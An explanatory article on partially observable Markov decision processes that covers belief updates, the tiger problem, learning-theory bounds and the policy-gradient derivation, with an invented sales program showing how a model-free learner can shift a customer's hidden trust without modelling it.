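# Partially observable Markov decision processes and how model-free reinforcement learning can learn to control hidden state

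## What is a partially observable Markov decision process?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts, one step at a time, in a world whose full state it cannot see. The usual example is a robot in an office building whose sensors can detect a corridor or a corner. Many corridors look alike, so the robot cannot tell which floor it is on from a single reading. Control theorists and operations researchers developed the model starting in the 1960s. Engineers and scientists have since applied it to problems such as machine maintenance, aircraft collision avoidance and the treatment of heart disease.

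The model also lets us ask precisely whether a program can learn to change something that it cannot observe and has no concept of. In a POMDP, the unobserved thing is part of the world's state, and the program changes it by taking actions that make some of its values more likely than others. "No concept of" is harder to define, and depends on how much information the program has when it starts. The programs in question are reinforcement learners, which try actions, receive a number called the reward after each one, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward.

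### Acting with the state in full view

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition rule T and a reward rule R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the expected reward for that step. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state can therefore act optimally without any memory of the past.

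A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To compare policies one needs a measure of success over time, and the common choice is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a learner meant to maximise that alone is called myopic. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the total undiscounted reward the agent would expect if the run ended after every step with probability 1 − γ.

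### Taking the state away

*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the general framework for controlling such a process when the controller does not observe the state. Three decades later, Kaelbling and colleagues popularized the operations-research work on this problem in artificial intelligence. Their definition, still the usual starting point, adds a set of observations and an observation rule to the MDP. The robot example in the right-hand column below is mostly theirs, but the penalties come from a similar example in *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003).

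| Symbol | Name | Meaning | For an office robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | States | Every way the world can be | The robot's true position |
| A | Actions | Everything the agent can do | Move forward, turn |
| T(s, a, s′) | Transition rule | Probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | A command to move sometimes leaves the robot where it was, or carries it too far |
| R(s, a) | Reward rule | Expected reward for action a in state s | A penalty for a flat battery or a fall down the stairs |
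| Ω | Observations | Every reading the agent can receive | Corridor, corner, T-junction, L-junction |
| O(s′, a, o) | Observation rule | Probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′ | A T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction |
| γ | Discount factor | Weight of a reward per step of delay | How much tomorrow's battery matters today |

The details of the definition vary between textbooks. For example, Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, makes the observation depend only on the state and adds a probability distribution for the starting state. Neither change matters for what follows.

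The hidden state is the part of the state that the agent does not observe. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025) uses a 14-by-14 grid in which the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch. The same patch can occur in many places, so the agent's position is partly hidden.

### Belief

An agent that cannot see the state may need to base its actions on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Histories grow without limit, but an agent that knows the environment's rules can condense its history into a belief, which is a probability for every state given that history. Lambrechts credits Åström with establishing that the best policy based on beliefs does as well as the best policy based on whole histories. This works because of the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The probabilities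 of the next state therefore depend only on the present belief and the action, and older details of the history don't improve the prediction.

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s is the predicted probability of s′. It adds up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each state s, weighted by how likely the agent thought s was. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that would have made the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

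Kaelbling and colleagues apply the formula to a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other three look identical. The action EAST succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. At the start, the agent thinks squares 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely. It goes east and does not see the goal. Square 1 now has a raw score of 0.067 and squares 2 and 4 have 0.3 each, which rescale to beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The agent goes east again and still does not see the goal. Its belief in square 4 rises to 0.736, with 0.164 on square 2 and 0.10 on square 1. Although both observations were the same, the agent can now make a fairly confident guess about its position because it remembered what it had done and knew how its actions work.

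A POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, with the expected reward for an action equal to Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this is the true expected reward because the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so they match the true probabilities. The agent therefore cannot earn more reward merely by believing that it is in a good state.

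### The tiger problem

The standard small example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of +10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and lets it hear a growl from the left or the right. The growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

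With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so the agent should pay to listen. Say it hears a growl on the left. The update formula gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is now worth

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5

which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. Had the second growl come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

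With one step left, the agent does better to open the safer door than to listen once its belief exceeds 0.90, the point at which both actions are worth −1. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when the number of steps is unlimited, the best policy is to listen until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two, then open the opposite door. If the agent hears less accurately, it needs a larger lead. At 65% accuracy, the lead is five growls, which by the same formula corresponds to a belief of about 0.96.

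### Hidden state that actions can move

In the tiger problem, the hidden state is the tiger's location, which the agent can find out but cannot control. Listening leaves the tiger in place. Opening either door resets the problem, with the tiger equally likely to be behind each door.

That is true of this example but not of POMDPs in general. The transition rule takes the action as an argument, and in the row of four squares the agent's moves change its own position, which it cannot see. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does some of both. The agent chooses all its actions by the same rule, taking whichever one leads to the highest expected return.

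The hidden state can also be another person's attitude. In an invented example, a sales program talks to a customer who either trusts it or is wary of it, and the program never observes which. It can give a sales pitch or plain advice. A pitch earns an average reward of 10 from a trusting customer and 1 from a wary one, and doesn't change the customer's trust. Advice earns nothing, but it makes a wary customer trusting half of the time, so T(wary, advise, trusting) = 0.5 in the notation above. Trust is hidden, like the tiger's position, but here an action can shift it in a particular direction.

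Whether advising first is better depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the customer starts out wary and two steps remain. Pitching twice is worth 1 + γ, while advising and then pitching is worth γ(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 5.5γ. Advising first is therefore better for any γ above about 0.22. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.95, compared with 1.9 for pitching twice. A program that maximized only immediate reward would pitch every time. The larger return from advising first is available even if the program has no representation of trust, though a given learner might never find it.

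### What "unknown" removes

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the transition, observation and reward rules. Abel and Herrmann call computing the best policy from complete knowledge of the process "planning". Kaelbling and colleagues worked on planning throughout, and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman), also starts from a complete model of the environment. In an unknown POMDP, the learner isn't given these rules and must improve by interacting with the world, which is the reinforcement learning problem.

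A learner that doesn't know the rules may still know the list of states. In the tiger problem, it would know that there is a tiger behind either the left door or the right one, but not how reliable the growls are or what reward opening each door brings. The rules contain 30 numbers, 12 for transitions, 12 for observations and 6 for rewards, which the learner can try to estimate from experience. Such a learner has something like a concept of the tiger because its designer supplied the list of states.

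A learner may also lack the list of possible hidden states. It then has no variable labelled "tiger" or "trust" and doesn't know how many hidden states there are. It has only its observations, actions and rewards. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan objected that methods which estimate the state while learning usually assume the number of states is known in advance, which they considered a strong assumption about the environment. It would be very strong for a hidden state such as a customer's mood. The question about a program with "no concept" of what it changes concerns learners that start without the list. They may still form some internal stand-in for the hidden state during training, but only experiments can settle whether they do.

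Hasinoff describes another arrangement, in which the learner doesn't know the rules but can practise in a simulator that follows them, without acting in the real world. The simulator doesn't change the present question much, since the learner still has to find out by trial what its actions lead to.

The belief update requires the transition function T and the observation function O, so a learner without them cannot compute it, as Lambrechts notes. The learner has only its history of actions and observations to work from.

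### Policies with and without memory

The crudest approach is to treat each observation as if it were the state. A policy that uses only the current observation is called memoryless. Such a policy does badly in the two-door problem. The agent never has more than one growl to go on, which supports a belief of at most 0.85, and opening a door at that belief loses 6.5 on average. Its best option is to listen forever, losing 1 per step. Hasinoff points out more generally that even the best memoryless policy can perform poorly when the task requires gathering information.

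Singh and colleagues devised an even smaller example, with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the actions swap roles. An agent that always takes A receives R at most once, then −R forever. An agent that chooses at random with equal probability averages 0, so acting randomly can be better than any fixed choice for a memoryless agent. An agent that alternates between A and B receives R at every step, except perhaps the first. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is at best −8 for a fixed action, 0 on average for random choice, and at least 8 for alternation, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the state.

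The observations in this example carry no information. To alternate, the agent needs to remember only its own last action, which takes one bit of memory. Its actions also set the hidden state on every successful step, so an agent that alternates controls a variable it never observes, without anything that amounts to an estimate of it. The world and its regularity are too simple to settle much about realistic cases, but the example shows that an agent can control a hidden variable without knowledge of it.

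*Learning Policies with External Memory* describes memoryless policies as performing fairly well in many partially observable domains. Where they perform poorly, researchers have added memory in several ways. Hasinoff's review includes learners that keep the last few observations, and one that has a single bit of storage and extra actions to set and clear it. The modern method is a recurrent neural network, which reads the history one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory vector, from each step to the next. The literature often calls this vector the network's "hidden state", which is easy to confuse with the hidden state of the world. The vector is part of the agent and is not guaranteed to match anything outside it.

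### Learning with and without a model

When the environment's rules are unknown, a model-based learner uses its experience to build a model of how the environment behaves, for instance by predicting the next observation and reward, and then works out a policy from that model. A model-free learner adjusts a policy, or an estimate of future return, directly from the rewards. When Hasinoff wrote, there was some debate about whether the model was worth building. A model is harder to build under partial observability because the regularities the learner picks up may depend on the policy it was following, and Hasinoff found few theoretical guarantees for the approach.

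Model-free methods come in two main kinds. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making actions more probable when high returns followed them. Value-based methods estimate how much return each action will bring, and then favour the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known of these, and Lambrechts gives the version for hidden state, in which the history simply takes the place of the state. After each step the learner corrects its estimate Q(h, a), the return it expects after taking action a at the end of history h:

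Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the latest reward, h′ is the history with the latest action and observation added, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the learner's previous estimate and its new one, which is r plus the discounted value of its best next action. The rule does not use the state, T, O or R, so the learner can apply it however little it knows about the world. In practice there are too many histories to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the values and the correction changes the network's weights.

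The hidden state still affects this calculation through r. The POMDP's reward rule R(s, a) depends on the full state, including the part that the agent never observes. A planner that already has the rules can compute expected rewards without receiving any, but a learner without them has to receive rewards, so the setting normally provides these separately from observations. Hasinoff describes the agent as getting an observation related to the state "as well as a special reward signal". Each training sample in Lambrechts likewise contains a history, an action, a reward and the next observation, but not the state.

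In the sales example, the program never observes trust, but a pitch earns 10 on average if the customer trusts the program and 1 if not, and the training algorithm uses these earnings as rewards to update the policy. The policy itself doesn't need the rewards as inputs, and after training it can keep acting as it learned to even if no more rewards arrive. If a pitch earned the same from wary and trusting customers, the rewards would give the learner no reason to prefer either kind. Advice that wins a customer's trust earns nothing when the program gives it. The money comes a step later, after a pitch, so the learner has to connect the reward to the earlier advice, a problem known as credit assignment.

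## How hard is an unknown POMDP to learn?

In the sales example, the money arrives one step after the advice that made it possible. If it arrived thirty steps later, and only after thirty correct actions in a row, no learner could reliably find that sequence. Theorists have built cases like this to find out how hard partially observable problems can get, and have looked for conditions that make them easier. Most of their results are about learning a near-optimal policy, but a learner can influence a hidden variable without one.

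### Planning with the rules known

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is hard even when the model is known and nothing has to be learned. A computer can find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the task is PSPACE-complete when the agent only partially observes the state, even over a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. A fast planner for POMDPs would therefore give fast solutions to many other problems that have resisted decades of effort, so few computer scientists expect one to exist. One reason planning is hard is the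 number of possible histories. An agent that receives one of two observations at each step can receive about a million different sequences in 20 steps, and the best policy may need a different plan for each.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every POMDP and every target, whether some policy reaches that target. Discounting makes this less serious in practice, since a planner can ignore the distant future and accept a small error. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 100 steps contribute less than 0.003% of the largest possible return.

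Settling for a good policy instead of the best one doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that, for several variants of the problem, fast algorithms probably cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. All of these are worst-case results, and many individual POMDPs, including the tiger problem, are easy.

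### The combination lock

A learner that doesn't know the rules also needs experience, which no amount of computing power can replace. Theorists call the number of trials it needs the sample complexity. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) uses a POMDP that works like a combination lock to show how large this number can be.

At each step the hidden state is either good or bad. It starts good and stays good only while the agent takes the one secret action for each step. A single wrong action makes it bad for the rest of the run. Good and bad states produce the same observations, and the only reward comes at the end, if the state is still good, so the learner gets no hint during the run that it has gone wrong, or where.

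Two actions and 30 steps give 2³⁰ possible sequences, about 1.07 billion. A failed run rules out only the sequence just tried, so a learner needs about 537 million runs for an even chance of opening the lock, which would take 17 years at one run per second. In the version by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the final reward is also noisy, so the learner has to repeat sequences to judge them. For K actions, H steps and a policy within ε of the best, they get a bound of order K^H/ε² runs.

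*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses similar locks to show that any algorithm can need on the order of A^(H−1) runs, where A is the number of actions. The exponent is one lower because the paper's runs end with an observation and contain only H − 1 actions. The bound holds even if the learner only has to find a policy within 1/4 of the best, and only has to succeed half the time.

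If the agent could see the state turn bad, it could find the secret actions one at a time. With two actions and 30 steps, it would need at most 31 runs. More generally, *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the sample complexity of fully observed problems is only polynomial in the number of steps.

Finding the lock's right sequence by trial and error takes exponentially many attempts. But an agent that has the sequence keeps the hidden state good on every run, without any information about that state.

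### When observations reveal enough

Learning theorists have mostly responded by studying POMDPs in which the observations carry some information about the state. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a dialogue agent that sees what a user writes but not the user's intent or satisfaction. The user's words are presumably evidence of both, so this problem is probably not a pure combination lock. How much they reveal would have to be measured.

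Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) made the requirement precise in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*. They put the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each state, and call the POMDP "weakly revealing" if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least some α > 0. Roughly, α measures how much of the difference between two beliefs shows up in the observations the agent can expect. If growls come from the tiger's side 85% of the time, the smallest singular value is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. At 65% accuracy it is 0.3, and at 50%, where the growls are useless, it is 0. In the combination lock it is 0 until the last step.

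The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted return, runs that policy, adds the result to the data and repeats. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the number of runs it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in 1/α and 1/ε. When single observations don't reveal enough about the hidden state, a series of m observations may, but the bound then includes a factor of A^m. Some such problems provably require around A^(m−1) runs.

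This result concerns information rather than practical learning. The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, and it needs the number of hidden states as an input to list the candidate models. The result gives no guarantee for a model-free learner that has no list of states.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) also addresses computing time. Its condition, observability, requires that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. For the growls this fraction is again 0.7, and Liu and colleagues show that the two conditions are equivalent up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations. Under observability, the effect of older observations tends to fade as new ones arrive. An algorithm can therefore treat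 short stretches of recent history as the states of an ordinary MDP.

The learner must explore, but it cannot aim for particular hidden states because it never sees them. Golowich and colleagues instead look for a small set of policies whose observation frequencies can be combined to give those of any other policy. By running these policies, the algorithm visits every hidden state it can reach, without knowing which one it is in. The time and number of samples it needs are both quasipolynomial in the problem size n, or roughly n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, which is too many for practical use but far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, that exponential growth would give. Under standard assumptions no algorithm can do much better, since even planning takes quasipolynomial time in such problems.

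The missing information can also come from an action that measures the hidden state but has negative effects later. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that polynomially many samples are enough to learn when the agent has such an action.

### A critic that sees the state

Many practical systems train in a simulator, where the designer can read the full state. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a critic that estimates future return. Only the actor is needed after training, so the designer can show the critic the hidden state while giving the actor only the history.

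*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares error bounds for critics with and without this access. Its bound for the critic that sees the state lacks the error terms caused by aliasing, which happens when the agent's memory is the same in different situations. However, a critic that sees the state but not the history gives the policy biased updates. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves, under standard hardness assumptions, that the basic version of the method can still need more than polynomially many samples, even in observable POMDPs. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), there is still no detailed theoretical justification for learners that also build a model of the world.

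In experiments, giving the critic more information does not always help. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) tested critics that received a few selected signals instead of the full state. In the Car-Flag task, these critics learned faster and collected more reward than both a full-state critic and a history-only critic. In a memory game, the full-state critic had trouble converging, probably because much of the state was irrelevant.

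A designer can also train an expert that sees the state and then train the real policy to imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies when this beats ordinary reinforcement learning, and notes that it takes less computation but has well-known failure modes. In the tiger problem, for example, an expert that sees the tiger never needs to listen, so a policy that copies it opens a door straight away and loses 45 on average.

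All of these methods need a record of the hidden state during training. A simulator has a record of a robot's position, but a sales program has no record of a customer's trust. A learner with no concept of what it changes must learn without this record.

### Hidden worlds that look the same

A learner cannot discover some facts about hidden state, however much data it collects. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows its actions and observations but not the states or how many there are. The agent acts at random and counts how often one series of observations follows another, given the actions taken. Under the paper's assumptions, the rank of the resulting table equals the number of hidden states, so the agent can work out that number from experience alone. It can also recover much of the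 transition rule, but not the details of movement between states that always look alike.

To prove that no method could do better from such data, they constructed two different worlds that produce identical observations. Each has three states in a row, here called A, B and C. The action "sense" gives a reading of 1 in state A and 0 elsewhere. "Reset" gives the same reading as "sense" and returns the agent to A. "Float" always gives 0 and moves the agent at random. The table shows the probabilities for "float" in each world. Those for the second world were worked out from the transformation that Shaw and colleagues give, and two of its states were relabelled to make the worlds easier to compare.

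| Float from | World 1: to A, B, C | World 2: to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| B | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| C | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Suppose the agent resets, floats twice and then senses. In world 1, it reads 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. In world 2, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475, which is also 0.41. After three floats, the probability is 0.314 in both worlds. The agent is more likely to reach B in world 2 but less likely to return to A, and the two differences cancel exactly. The same is true of every other sequence of actions.

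If rewards depend only on what the agent observes, any policy earns the same in both worlds, so a model-free learner loses no reward by confusing them. But the data don't determine how to keep the agent in state B, if that is the goal. In simulations, Shaw and colleagues found that a standard model-fitting method (expectation-maximization) repeatedly produced models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong hidden rules.

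Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, give conditions under which a model that fits the data well must also be close to the true model, apart from the names of the states. Their result covers problems with more states than observations, but it requires, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action. They also note that nobody knows whether near-optimal behaviour requires recovering the true model when the number of steps is unlimited. The theory therefore leaves open the possibility that a learner might control hidden state very well without ever modelling it accurately.

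### Rewards that never arrive

In the worlds above, the learner observes its rewards. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies the case where the reward depends on hidden state and the agent doesn't perceive it. In her example of an impossible case, the agent receives the same observation at every step, whatever it does, and the best action under one of two hypotheses about the world is the wrong action under the other. The agent's experience can't distinguish the hypotheses, so it cannot learn which action to take, even though no mistake is irreversible.

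Her solution is to allow only rewards that some experiment could estimate. She imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to check the result, but this ruins the paperclips, so most of the time it must work without seeing them. It can still learn which lever movements work by checking occasionally. But it could never learn to produce something that had no observable effect.

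The same limit applies to the sales program if trust never affects its earnings, though it might still change a customer's trust by accident.

### What learners lose by forgetting

A learner with too little memory can fail even when the hidden state affects every reward. In a two-state example by Singh and colleagues, a memoryless agent does best in the long run by acting at random. Its return is still lower than that of an agent that sees the state, by R/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Singh and colleagues therefore included random policies in the search and defined value for a distribution over states.

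*Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with proving that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution). Ordinary Q-learning may not settle on an answer if it treats observations as states. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that small departures from the Markov assumption usually do little harm, but that Q-learning oscillates in some simple environments. Part of the problem is that Q-learning updates each estimate using its own estimate for the next observation, which may stand for several different states. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports better results from sarsa(λ), a related method that gives more weight to the rewards that actually follow.

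A short memory can be enough if the distant past stops affecting the agent's belief about the current state. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, studied Q-learning on a fixed window of recent observations and actions. They proved that it converges, and that the resulting policy is near-optimal under filter stability, with an error bound that depends on the length of the window. Filter stability means that different initial beliefs converge when they are updated on the same observations and actions.

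For example, suppose two agents are listening for the tiger, and one starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is on the left while the other starts with 0.2. After two growls from the left, their beliefs are 0.97 and 0.89, and after four they are 0.999 and 0.996. What happened before those growls hardly affects what to do next. But in the combination lock, an agent that forgets a mistake sees nothing before the end that reveals it.

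Longer windows are more accurate but harder to learn from, because the number of possible contents grows exponentially with length. With three actions and two observations, a window of five steps has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible contents, and a window of ten has about 60 million. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the approach by analyzing how many samples a learner with a fixed window needs when it must also keep a second quantity within a limit.

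### Recurrent learners in experiments

A recurrent network can learn what to keep in its memory vector instead of storing a fixed window. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov found that carefully tuned model-free learning with such networks did at least as well as specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments. The developers of the specialised methods had used these environments themselves. Researchers had previously regarded the recurrent approach as a weak baseline, and Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov suspected that poor implementation was to blame.

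The tasks included simulated robots with hidden velocities, robots whose friction and density varied between runs, and games in which the reward came long after the action that led to it. On two of the delayed-reward games, the recurrent learner needed about 100 times fewer samples than a method designed for such problems. It was clearly outperformed on two tasks in which a simulated ant or humanoid had to find out which direction to run.

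Implementation details greatly affected performance. Replacing the underlying learning algorithm raised the score on one ant task from 311 to 2,124. Adding past rewards to the network's inputs raised the score on a walking task from 982 to 1,345, probably because the rewards helped reveal the robot's hidden velocity. The best length for training sequences varied by task.

The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent learner, since Ni and colleagues reported whichever of their variants worked best on each set of tasks. The hidden states were also fairly easy to infer; for instance, a few positions in a row are enough to estimate a velocity. Later work has improved on learners that have only their history, for example by giving the critic the selected signals described above, but these methods again need extra information during training. The experiments show that a model-free learner can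 often cope with hidden state in practice, despite the exponential bounds, but they don't establish whether its memory vector comes to represent that state.

### Influence without an optimal policy

The combination lock is hard because its reward is all or nothing. Suppose we keep the 30 steps, the two actions and the useless observations, but change the hidden state to a count of how many times the agent has taken action A. The reward at the end is that count divided by 30. There are still about a billion sequences, and the agent still gets no useful information until the run ends.

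This version is easy to learn. An agent that picks A half the time earns 0.5 on average, and one that picks it 60% of the time earns 0.6. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.09, so 20 runs of each policy are usually enough to show which is better. The learner can then try 70%, and so on, until it is driving the hidden count to its maximum, without needing to know that there is a count.

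The sales example is similar. A program that has two steps with a wary customer can choose from only four action sequences, so a few dozen customers would be enough for it to learn that advising first earns a higher return. Even an imperfect policy would help. If the program advised only one wary customer in five before pitching, and pitched twice to the rest, its average return at γ = 0.9 would rise from 1.9 to about 2.5.

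The lower bounds show that no learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every POMDP, but they don't rule out influence on a particular hidden variable. If small changes in someone's trust or opinions slightly increase reward, and the increase reaches the learner soon enough to stand out from the noise, the problem is much more like the counter than the lock.

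## How can a learner control a variable it neither sees nor models?

In the counting example, the learner compared the returns of two policies and moved towards the better one. Practical algorithms usually instead adjust the policy slightly after each run or batch of runs, in a direction calculated from the actions and rewards. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of these algorithms, called REINFORCE, and proved that on average the adjustment points towards higher reward. The proof also holds when part of the state is hidden, and it shows why the learner needs no information about that part.

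### Deriving the policy gradient

A policy has adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and its expected return is J(θ). The gradient, ∇J, lists how fast the expected return changes as each number in θ increases. A learner that can estimate the gradient can improve its policy by moving θ a small step in that direction.

The derivation starts from the probability of a complete run τ, meaning every state, observation and action from beginning to end. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it as a product. With T and O for the transition and observation rules, as before, and hₜ for the history at step t, the product is

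P(τ) = P(s₀) P(o₀ | s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) O(sₜ₊₁, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Each step contributes three factors: the probability that the policy picks the action, the probability of the next state, and the probability of the next observation. The expected return is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by these probabilities:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

Changing θ makes some runs more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change the return of any particular run. The gradient is therefore

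∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ)

The learner can't use this yet, because P(τ) contains T and O, which it doesn't know. A rule from calculus helps here. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and

∇J = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over runs, which the learner can estimate by acting in the world and averaging the results. It still has to compute ∇log P(τ) for each run. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

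log P(τ) = log P(s₀) + log P(o₀ | s₀) + Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + log T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + log O(sₜ₊₁, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) ]

Only the policy terms contain θ. The starting state, the transitions and the observations follow rules that belong to the world, so changing θ leaves those terms as they were and their gradients are zero. What remains is

∇J = E[ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where E stands for the average over runs. The learner can compute every part of this. It knows its own action probabilities, and it has received the rewards that make up G(τ). *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) defines "model-free" by this property, that one can write the gradient without an explicit model of the transitions. The policy can be memoryless or, as in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), a recurrent network.

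The transition rule still affects the result, because it determines how often each kind of run occurs. If an action tends to move a hidden variable in a direction that increases reward, runs that include that action have higher returns on average.

### What each action gets credit for

So far, the formula multiplies every action's term by the return of the whole run, including rewards that came before the action. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that these earlier rewards can be left out. For any history, the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of ∇log π over those actions is zero. A reward that has already arrived is the same whichever action comes next, and multiplying it by something that averages zero gives zero. The gradient becomes

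∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (γᵗ rₜ + γᵗ⁺¹ rₜ₊₁ + γᵗ⁺² rₜ₊₂ + …) ]

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course, explains that rewards received before an action only add noise when judging that action, so a learner that drops them needs fewer runs. The learner then credits each action with the sum of all the reward that followed it, whether that reward came about through things the learner observed or through things it did not.

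The sales program shows how this works in numbers. The customer starts out wary, two steps remain, and γ is 0.9. The program always pitches at the second step, and has to learn whether to advise or pitch at the first. Let θ be a single number that sets the probability of advising through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the program currently advises half the time, the slope of log π is +0.5 when it advises and −0.5 when it pitches. Treating the average earnings from a pitch as exact, three things can happen:

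| First step | Probability | Return | Change to θ (slope × return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise, and the customer becomes trusting | 0.25 | 9.0 | +4.50 |
| Advise, and the customer stays wary | 0.25 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Pitch | 0.50 | 1.9 | −0.95 |

The average change is +0.76, so the program gradually learns to advise first. Its only information about which of the first two rows occurred is the money it earns. If advice had no effect on trust, the first row would never occur, the average change would be −0.25, and the program would learn to pitch, using the same formula. The average change is also −0.25 at γ = 0, because the earnings from the second step no longer count.

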